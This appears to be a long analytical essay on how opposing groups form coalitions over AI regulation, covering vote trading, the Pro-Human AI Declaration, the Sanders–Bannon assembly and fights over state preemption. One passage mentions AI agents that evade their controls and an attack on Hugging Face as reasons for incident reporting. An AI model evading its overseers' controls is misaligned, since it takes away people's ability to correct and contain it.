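The weak assumption is that the decisions are independent. Groups that trust the same organiser or hear the same arguments tend to accept the same demands. If each group accepts either the whole list or none of it, five demands have the same 53% chance as one. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in 2026 agreed on five demands, which would have had about a 1 in 900,000 chance if their decisions had been independent. They all agreed partly because attorneys general who disliked the letter could decline to sign it. They also do the same job and probably hear similar complaints.

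If the groups' decisions aren't independent, the chance that all six accept a single demand could range from 40%, if no two groups ever refuse together, to 90%, if they always decide alike. For five demands, the range is 0% to 90%. A short list is therefore safer for an organiser who doesn't know how the groups' decisions are related.

She might still start with a long list of demands. If the six groups discuss five demands and keep only those that all six accept, the independent model gives a 98% chance that at least one survives. The calculation also ignores vote trading, in which a group accepts a demand it dislikes in return for support on another.

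Specific harms also tend to have identifiable victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that people gave roughly twice as much to a charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about hunger. But Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and found no such difference, so a victim's story may not raise much money. A victim can still help a coalition by testifying to legislators, bringing a lawsuit and contradicting a company that denies the harm.

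Members who don't trust one another also need to see whether they got what they asked for. If the incident reports that California requires are public, a union and a safety group can each check whether a company met the 15-day deadline. They could not check a promise to develop AI responsibly in the same way.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text on interest groups, contrasts the National Rifle Association with the Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011. The association wants as few limits on gun ownership as possible and no legal liability for gun makers, so it knows which legislators to reward after a vote. Some Occupy members drafted workable programmes, but others rejected them because they thought making feasible demands legitimised the powers they opposed. The comparison suggests that clear demands help a group succeed, but the association also had wealthy backers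 and members in many states, so its demands can't fully explain its success.

Finally, members of a narrow coalition can keep fighting over other issues. Fairplay and the Electronic Frontier Foundation could oppose each other over age checks and still jointly ask companies to open their safety records to outside researchers. Sunstein observed that people who lose a narrowly reasoned case "lose a decision, but not the world". Similarly, a group that gives way on one clause of a joint bill hasn't conceded that its philosophy is wrong, though its supporters may still object to seeing its name beside an old opponent's.

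### Which concerns attract organisers

Even an easy agreement needs somebody to propose it and do the work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to predict who that would be from how a policy distributes its costs and benefits. Costs or benefits are *concentrated* if they fall on a few people or firms, and *diffuse* if many people each bear or receive a little. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson doubted economists' theories of regulatory capture, so he sent students to study government agencies before developing his own theory most fully in 1980.

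| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | American example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers | Payments to artists for training data |
| Many | A few | Client | Sugar subsidies | A tax break for data centres |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Car-safety laws of the 1960s | Compulsory audits of the most capable models |
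| Many | Many | Majoritarian | The creation of Social Security in 1935 | Public funding for safety research |

Olson's theory easily explains the tax break, where only the data-centre owners have enough at stake to organise. Both sides organise over payments to artists, and they will probably keep returning to the courts and the legislature to renegotiate. Neither supporters nor opponents of public funding for research have much reason to organise.

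The audits are a harder case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes big technology firms as ideally placed to get the laws they want, for reasons close to Olson's. It also cites the economist Sam Peltzman's point that the more people share in a benefit, the fewer are left to pay for it, so each payer has more reason to resist. By this reasoning, a law that protects everyone from a handful of AI companies should nearly always fail.

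In the 1960s, Congress passed car-safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson raised this case in a dispute that *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes. He thought that such laws depend on *political entrepreneurs*, who gain from the campaign itself. A legislator who attacks a dangerous product gets publicity and offends few voters. Another example is the congressman Henry Waxman, who helped people with rare diseases to organise. Congress then subsidised drugs for them. Entrepreneurs can advance their careers through such campaigns, which gives them a private reason to act that the typical group member in Olson's theory lacks.

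This kind of campaign can produce a poor law. Gustavsson explains that the sponsors usually attack an evil they can personify in a company or a victim. They have little reason to compromise, because it would weaken the moral appeal that won them support. Legislators moved by one teenager's conversations with a chatbot may write a rule that addresses those conversations but doesn't cover a more dangerous product.

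Where a policy falls in Wilson's categories also depends on what one compares it with. Gustavsson's example is a Swedish proposal to tax part of people's higher earnings at 60% instead of 65%. Compared with no income tax, the proposal makes high earners pay for everyone else's benefit, but compared with the existing rate, it benefits them at everyone else's expense. The same ambiguity affects preemption. A light federal AI law imposes costs on companies if the alternative is no regulation, but saves them money if it replaces strict state laws. A consumer group and a company lobbyist could therefore put the same bill in different rows of the table.

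Political bargaining can also change who bears a law's costs and who receives its benefits. An exemption for small developers, for example, concentrates the cost of an audit law on large ones. For this reason, *Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's distinction with a simpler one, whether each side is organised. That makes the current contest easier to describe, but it gives up Wilson's attempt to explain why one side organised.

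### Where AI safety and AI ethics researchers meet

If narrow concerns bring opponents together, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics should be able to find some they share, despite their political disputes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for shared concerns in 3,555 papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

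OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four categories by whether each score was high or low.

| Category | Engages with the other field's positions | Combines the fields' concerns | Papers |
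|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

*The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.*

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, but disengagement doesn't imply hostility, since the philosophy of fairness has little relevance to a paper on detecting software bugs. Few papers were openly confrontational, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's whole approach.

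Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by subject, using titles and abstracts, and found that ethics and safety researchers study many of the same problems, including how to explain an AI system's decisions, how benchmarks mislead, how people misuse models and why governance falls short. Their reasons often differ. For example, ethics researchers ask where training data came from so that somebody can be held to account, while safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised. Both groups could support a rule requiring developers to document their data without adopting each other's reasons.

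Other results fit the narrow view less well. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. Under the narrow view, one might expect researchers from the two fields to meet on technical problems and avoid arguing about values. The difference is partly due to the definitions, since a paper that discusses another field's positions will usually have to discuss its values. Still, the overlap in technical problems has not been enough to make researchers work on them together.

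The smaller counts are uncertain because a language model judged the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer categories. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were convinced, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The improvement is therefore not independent evidence that the model was right.

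The other 100 papers they checked were a random sample of the papers the model had labeled disengaged. The true share of disengaged papers would be 90% only if the model had mislabeled about 190 papers as disengaged. So the finding that most papers don't engage with the other field is fairly secure, but the difference between 72 coexisting papers and 59 bridging ones could easily be an error.

### Risks that have no victims yet

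A coalition that always focuses on the most visible harm may never address the largest one. Future victims of an AI catastrophe can't testify, because they don't know they will be victims. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about future victims of gun violence. It also discusses asteroid defence, which has almost no organised support, even though almost nobody opposes it and an impact could kill everyone.

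Campaigners can sometimes tie an abstract risk to a specific demand. If companies had to report serious incidents, a consumer group could learn about new kinds of fraud, and safety researchers could learn about AI agents that evade their controls. But the safety and ethics fields don't yet seem equally interested in such rules. Among the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed enforceable public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 from ethics. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the papers' themes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check its results against independent human judgements.

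A shock can also make a risk visible. After the attack on Hugging Face, people who feared uncontrolled AI agents could point to a victim, and campaigners had a specific demand, to close the gap in California's reporting rule. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* advises campaigners for neglected causes to have a finished plan ready for such moments. Public attention soon fades, and opponents can delay action until then by asking for further study.

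Waiting for a shock works only if people survive it and can still act. Those who fear human extinction think the worst failure might leave no second chance, so they have to use smaller incidents to win support, even if other people may see those incidents as unrelated, or argue for their larger concern directly. Arguing directly would require their partners to accept their reasons as well as their demand.

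### When an exemption buys off a member

Opponents can try to split a narrow coalition by giving one member what it wants. Suppose that authors, photographers and record companies are fighting a bill that would let AI companies train on copyrighted work without paying. If the bill fails, licences will cost the AI companies $1 billion a year, including $200 million for music. The AI companies offer to exempt recorded music from the bill. The record companies then have what they wanted and leave, and the coalition loses their lawyers and lobbyists. If the bill then passes, the AI companies still pay $200 million a year for music but save $800 million on everything else.

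Narrow coalitions are especially vulnerable to separate offers because their members may share nothing except the demand. A record company that leaves breaks no wider promise to photographers and may never need their help again. The members could agree at the start to refuse such offers, but nobody could make them keep their word.

A coalition is harder to split when opponents can't meet its demand for some members and not others. An AI company can license music without licensing photographs, but if it publishes its safety tests, unions and parents can both read them. Extra members also help, because if five of six groups are enough to win, opponents have to buy off two. This is a reason to combine a narrow demand with a wide membership.

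Exemptions can also help a coalition. For example, exempting small developers from an audit law might end their opposition with little harm to the public. An exemption is more worrying for campaigners when it removes a powerful ally and leaves most of the harm in place.

### Conditions that researchers could test

Anyone who studies only successful coalitions will find specific demands and sympathetic victims everywhere, because failed attempts leave few records. A better test would start with every AI bill introduced in several states over a year. Researchers would record the features of each bill before anyone knew which groups would support it, then see which bills united groups that usually disagree. If the narrow view is right, such groups should combine more often when:

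- the demand names who must do what, and the groups give the same answer when a researcher asks them separately what it requires;
- the harm has already happened to people who can describe it in public;
- each group had published its own reason for wanting the measure before the others approached it;
- the groups can check from public records whether companies obey the rule;
- no group has to abandon or contradict a position that its own supporters care about;
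- at least one politician, organisation or donor gains enough to do the early work;
- opponents can't satisfy one essential member without giving the rest most of what they want.

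## The view that a broad platform is needed

Advocates of a broad platform want parents' groups, unions and safety groups to campaign for a common programme, or at least under one general principle. If each group won only the measure it wants, a few companies could still decide how powerful AI systems become. Advocates argue that separate laws miss the largest risks and that members with more at stake are harder to buy off. They also think that a common opponent can hold together people who agree on little else.

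### What separate laws leave out

An AI company could label its AI-generated videos, keep its chatbots away from children, retrain the workers it displaces and report every accident within 15 days while still building a system that nobody can control. Rules requiring each of these steps may be worth having, but none of them limits what the company builds.

Small laws may also take pressure off legislators. In September 2026, the US House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect Americans from jumps in energy costs when companies build data centres. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes the vote as a nod to voters' anxiety about AI. A legislator who supported the bill could tell those voters that she had acted, though the bill would make no AI system safer. But a modest law can also lead to a stronger one, as when New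 York followed California with larger fines. It isn't obvious which effect is more common.

The March on Washington of August 1963 is probably the best American precedent for a broad platform. Its ten demands ranged from a civil-rights law to a federal jobs programme and a minimum wage of $2 an hour, so both civil-rights groups and trade unions had reasons to bring people. About 250,000 came. Congress met the demands separately and unevenly. It banned employment discrimination in 1964, but the minimum wage didn't reach $2 until 1974, when inflation had eroded much of its value.

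A common opponent makes cooperation easier because the groups only need to agree on whom to restrain. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) compared the two men's alliance to Churchill's with Stalin against Hitler. The comparison also suggests a weakness in such alliances, since Churchill and Stalin's broke down soon after Germany's defeat, when the victors had to agree on what to do next.

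### How vote trading lets a package pass

Suppose a parents' group, a union and a safety group vote on which measures to campaign for together. Each measure is worth 5 to the group that proposed it, and each of the other groups loses 2, in time, money and goodwill with legislators.

| Measure | Parents | Union | Safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chatbots for children | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| Retraining for displaced workers | −2 | +5 | −2 |
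| Audits of the most capable models | −2 | −2 | +5 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each measure fails by two votes to one if the groups vote on it separately. If they vote on all three as a package, it passes unanimously, because each group gains 5 and loses 4. Such vote trading works because an ordinary majority vote reflects how many people object to a measure but not how strongly they object.

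Vote trading weakens the earlier calculation favouring short lists, which assumed that a single unwelcome demand would turn a group against the whole list. Suppose each of the six groups still welcomes any one demand with probability 0.9, but values each welcome demand at 1 and accepts a list if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

| Cost of each unwelcome demand | Unwelcome demands a group will tolerate | Chance that all six groups accept five demands |
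|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 4% |

A single demand has a 53% chance in every row. The long list does better than that when objections are mild and much worse when they are strong.

Some objections are too strong to be traded away. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, campaigns for laws to protect children from both social media and AI. She told Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act. "We don't trade lives," she said. An organiser who assigned her objection a cost of 2 would badly misjudge her.

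### When packages fail

Vote trading depends on promises. If the three groups campaign for one measure at a time, the parents and the union will each be at +3 after the first two pass. Helping to pass the safety group's audits would lower each to +1, so both do better by breaking their promise, which leaves the safety group at −4. If the safety group expects this, it won't help with the first two measures. The union has the same worry about the parents, whose measure comes first, so nothing passes.

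Putting all three measures in one bill solves that problem, although most state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject. But the parents and the union could still drop the audits and pass a bill containing only their own two measures, which would give each of them +3 instead of +1. The safety group is secure only if the other two can't pass a bill without its support.

Opponents can also offer one member a separate deal. If AI companies agree to let the chatbot limits pass on condition that the parents abandon their partners, the parents end up with +5 instead of +1. A long list therefore keeps members from leaving only if they gain from one another's demands. If the retraining and the audits were each worth +1 to the parents, the whole package would be worth +7 to them, more than the +5 the companies offer.

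A package can also benefit its supporters while harming others. If small developers lose 2 from each measure, the three groups gain 3 in total while the developers lose 6. The standard historical example is the American tariff law of 1930. Members of Congress supported duties on one another's local products, and those duties hurt consumers and exporters.

Even the traders can end up worse off. Suppose each measure harms the other groups by 3 instead of 2. Two groups that trade votes on a pair of measures each gain 2, while the third loses 6. If each of the three possible pairs makes one such deal, every group gains 2 twice and loses 6 once, for a net loss of 2. William Riker and Steven Brams described this result in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). A platform that all members negotiate together is safer than a series of private deals, because nobody can ignore the losses a deal would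 impose on a third group.

### From one demand to 33 principles

The most ambitious attempt at a broad platform on AI comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose early supporters included Elon Musk. The institute had already tried a single demand in October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until the public wanted it and scientists had found a safe way to build it. Steve Bannon signed it alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*.

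In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The journalist Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that conservative academics and church leaders found themselves beside union representatives. She placed the meeting early in the month, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

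The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies' size and money tended to let their views dominate such meetings. Excluding companies answers part of the elite-capture critique, though the institute still chose who came.

The meeting led to 33 principles, which the institute published in March. They vary greatly in how closely they resemble a law.

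| Heading | Number | A fairly specific principle | A general principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly | Humanity must remain in control |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI corporations | Society should share AI's benefits broadly |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Companies must label AI content that people could mistake for human work | AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith |
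| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI systems | AI must not curtail individual liberty |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm | AI companies must not have undue influence over their own rules |

*Examples from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), paraphrased.*

Even the least popular principle was approved by 94% of those at the meeting, so only about five people objected to it. But if each of the 33 principles had drawn that many objections, spread at random among the participants, only about 13% of them would have approved of the whole list. Some signatories therefore probably accepted a few principles they disliked, much as a vote trader would. They gave up less than a vote trader does, however, because signing a principle doesn't put any measure into force.

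The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, signed even though the industry took no part in the drafting. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed too.

The declaration's 33 principles still left out things some members wanted. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the declaration and added eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

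### The assembly of 15 September 2026

The institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom before nearly 300 people. Curi's advance list of speakers included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the progressive congressman Greg Casar, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that, at the event, two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before the children killed themselves, and the actress Ashley Judd spoke about AI bias against women.

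Reports differed on whether Sanders and Bannon would appear together. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* announced that they had joined forces, but Il Foglio reported that Sanders's spokesperson had denied any coordination and said the two didn't wish to share the stage. They ended up using the same stage one after the other. WKAR, Shepard and Birnbaum, and Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, all report that Bannon spoke directly after Sanders, and none describes a joint appearance. A later article, The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI*, says they appeared together, which is true only in that they spoke at the same event.

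Bannon praised Sanders for summarising the risk well and said they were trying to rise above partisanship. They asked for different things.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Congress, with the president negotiating abroad | The president, by executive action |
| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No chips or technology for China, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |
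| At home | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Tougher restrictions on AI companies, after cutting China off |
| Common opponent | A handful of the richest people in the world | The "oligarchs" |

*Compiled from Curi, WKAR, and Shepard and Birnbaum.*

Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon wanted to bypass Congress because he thought a law to slow AI down would take too long. Sanders also needed the president, since Congress can't negotiate a treaty, so the two men disagreed less about who should act than the headlines implied. A determined president could have started on both requests that week.

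Their positions on China look harder to combine, but there is a Cold War precedent for pairing a treaty with export controls. Sanders cited the arms-control treaty that Ronald Reagan signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, when the United States and its allies were still restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Sanders could therefore accept limits on chip exports without giving up his treaty, though he would presumably not accept the expulsion of Chinese researchers.

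The two men barely qualify as a coalition. They shared an opponent and a wish to slow AI down, but they had no common text that either could have taken to a legislator or the White House.

### What followed up to December

Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. On 23 September Sanders and Casar published their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which did not result from the assembly because they had announced it beforehand. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In a statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare this penalty to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

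The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The article does not name Bannon among the supporters. Two of the assembly's speakers wrote the bill, which narrows the platform to one concern. The sponsors' summary contains no specific rules on children's chatbots, labelling or retraining.

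Bannon's approach led to a different kind of executive action. In late September, President Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the country ahead. He continued to reject broader regulation.

The conservative side of the movement then wrote its own platform. In October, Humans First, where Bannon's former correspondent Joe Allen is a senior fellow, published an "America First AI Policy" that proposes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Sanders and Casar's bill also mentions export controls, as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad. Export controls are perhaps the most promising subject for an incompletely theorised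 agreement between the two sides.

Democrats' victory in the November elections may have made such cooperation less likely, because Republicans have less reason to support a bill that Democrats present as their own. Casar called on the new House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). He and Sanders had already described their bill as a priority for a Democratic Congress (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

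### Objections and the organisers' replies

People can sign a general principle without agreeing on a remedy. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly accepts it, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would ban it permanently, so someone could sincerely sign the declaration and oppose the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

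Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, helped draft the declaration and regards it as a first step. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and allies from the other party joined in. Her argument is a fair defence of starting with principles. It also means campaigners can later judge the declaration by whether its signatories ever agree on the text of a law.

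Javorsky cites polls to answer the charge that the platform represents only its authors. In the institute's own survey of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Support for particular principles was lower but still high, with 69% wanting superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The results show that the principles appeal to both parties' voters, but they don't measure how many would accept a pause that raised prices or let a Chinese company take the lead, which is House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument against a moratorium.

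Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen in March that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. By September, the president was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Many politicians will attack a measure that puts human control into practice, even though few will attack the statement that humans should stay in charge.

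A partner can also drive away a group's own supporters. The Forward's *Sanders Demands Trump Withdraw Bannon Appointment* reports that in 2016 Sanders called Bannon a "racist individual" and demanded that Trump withdraw his appointment. Some of Sanders's supporters would not forgive an alliance with Bannon, particularly after he used the assembly to call for the removal of Chinese nationals. Speaking separately and publicly denying coordination probably limited the damage, but it also limited what the two could achieve, because lawmakers had no joint demand to respond to.

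In New Orleans, Javorsky repeatedly heard participants reply that nobody will be in a position to argue about other issues if AI goes wrong. This should persuade people who expect a catastrophe, but a union member who is mainly worried about her job has less reason to overlook what a coalition partner says about immigrants.

The risk on the right may be smaller than it looked. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) describes Amy Kremer, the founder of Women for Trump, urging conservatives at a West Virginia protest to oppose data centres. Trump's pollster had warned candidates that unqualified support for more data centres was a losing position. Bannon was therefore joining opposition that already existed among Trump's voters. This doesn't show how those voters feel about Sanders. A pollster could find out by describing the same AI bill to everyone, telling a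 random half that Bannon and Sanders both support it, and comparing the answers within each party.

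## Whether narrow demands win: AI laws and votes, 2025–2026

Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same assembly but did not agree on a text. In other AI disputes of 2025 and 2026, people who disagreed about nearly as much voted for the same text, usually on a much narrower question. If they agreed because the question was narrower, narrow demands should have won more often than broad ones in similar circumstances. But the circumstances were seldom similar, because some campaigns only had to stop a measure while others had to get one through several votes.

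### How a freeze on state AI laws reached the Senate

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea of a freeze on state AI regulation to a May 2024 blog post by the policy analyst Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year freeze into President Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by one vote.

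The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the rule by tying the ban to funding. Under his version, states had to stop regulating AI to get part of a new $500 million broadband fund. A state that took this money also risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund. That share equalled 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's, so the states under most pressure to accept were rural and mostly Republican.

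Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, organised more than 140 civil-society groups. The opponents were protecting different things:

- The attorneys general wanted to keep laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated scam calls.
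- Governors and state legislators wanted to keep their power to make law. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed to child-safety rules that he had signed.
- Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents wanted chatbot companies to remain accountable for harm to children.
- Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep the state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, objected to special treatment for big technology companies.
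- Dario Amodei of Anthropic sympathised with the wish for simpler rules, but objected to removing state laws without a federal plan to replace them.

They could all support deleting the provision without settling what the states should do with the power they kept.

The ban's supporters were less united than they looked. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea came mainly from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies also wanted the ban but worried that asking for it would look greedy.

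### The offer to artists and parents

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the ban, they needed four Republicans. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republican senators had openly opposed the ban from the start of the Senate debates. Winning back one of them would produce a 50–50 tie, and the amendment would fail. Other Republicans had voiced concerns, so the margin against the ban may have been wider, but Cruz had good reason to think that one senator could save it.

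He chose Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had long campaigned for children's online safety and for her state's musicians. Over the last weekend of June, he offered to cut the ten years to five and to exempt state laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, and she accepted. A separate offer like this ought to split a narrow coalition, since parents and artists would keep their laws while most of the other opponents lost theirs.

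The agreement lasted less than a day. Its text also targeted state laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said this would apply even to the laws it supposedly exempted. A chatbot company could then have argued in court that a child-safety law was too burdensome. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the deal a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation. On Monday night, Blackburn joined her in proposing to delete the whole provision. Blackburn told the Senate that states had passed laws on online privacy and deepfakes where Congress had failed to.

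*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Blackburn explained the collapse by citing problems with the language, while Cruz blamed "outside interests". Both explanations could be true, because outside critics were among those pointing out the problems. Cruz also said that the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had stayed. He had an obvious motive to say so, but judging by the arithmetic, he may have been right.

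The 99–1 vote exaggerates how strong opposition to the freeze was. The coalition against it may have been one senator away from defeat before the deal collapsed. After that, senators who had favoured the freeze had little to gain by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

Even if Cruz had won in the Senate, the freeze might not have survived. The bill had to return to the House, where the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene had said she would oppose any version that included the freeze. The House passed the bill without the freeze by 218 to 214, so two more Republican defections would have tied the vote and defeated the bill. But Greene would have faced great pressure to give way, because the bill contained most of the president's programme.

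### Preemption after the vote

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, immediately promised to keep trying. By November 2025, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding it to the annual defence bill but didn't have enough support. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 then made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money, which was part of what Cruz had attempted.

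In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for it. The Republican Jay Obernolte said in February 2025 that Congress couldn't "preempt something with nothing", but he then backed the ten-year freeze. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that paired federal rules with a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws on AI development, so it was narrower and shorter than the 2025 version.

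One safety group thought the draft did too little on advanced AI, while many state legislators objected to any freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican on the December panel, called three years "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties for AI developers. It would have kept state protections for minors and state rules for companies that use AI systems. Trahan's November rewrite would preempt only weaker state laws. In a year and a half, the proposals had gone from ten years with no federal rules to a minimum standard that states could exceed.

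The strongest argument for preemption is that state laws conflict. When Obsolete asked supporters of preemption for examples of contradictory laws, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute cited 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions are a nuisance, but a company can usually comply with the strictest. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave a better example on the December panel, as Keith reports. Some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. A federal rule could resolve that conflict without freezing every other state law.

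By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption statute. Federal officials had more success opposing individual state bills. In February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's bill, HB 286, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In May, Colorado's governor signed a rewritten AI law that was weaker than the original. Businesses had also objected to the original, so it isn't clear how much the federal pressure mattered.

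### A unanimous vote on children's chatbots

The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support, for anyone under 18. It would also make chatbots disclose that they aren't human and create criminal penalties for companies whose products engage children in sexual conversations or push them towards self-harm. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025.

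The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, with parents of dead or injured children in the room. At the same meeting, the committee split 12–10 along party lines on three of the president's nominees (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Results of Executive Business Meeting*, 2026).

The bill they approved was narrower than the original. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) lists the changes that the senators adopted just before the vote:

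- Only companion chatbots would have to check ages, not AI systems in general.
- Offering a chatbot that merely risked having sexual conversations with minors would no longer be a crime.
- Chatbots would disclose that they aren't human at the start of each conversation, but not every 30 minutes.
- The maximum criminal fine would rise to $250,000 per offence.

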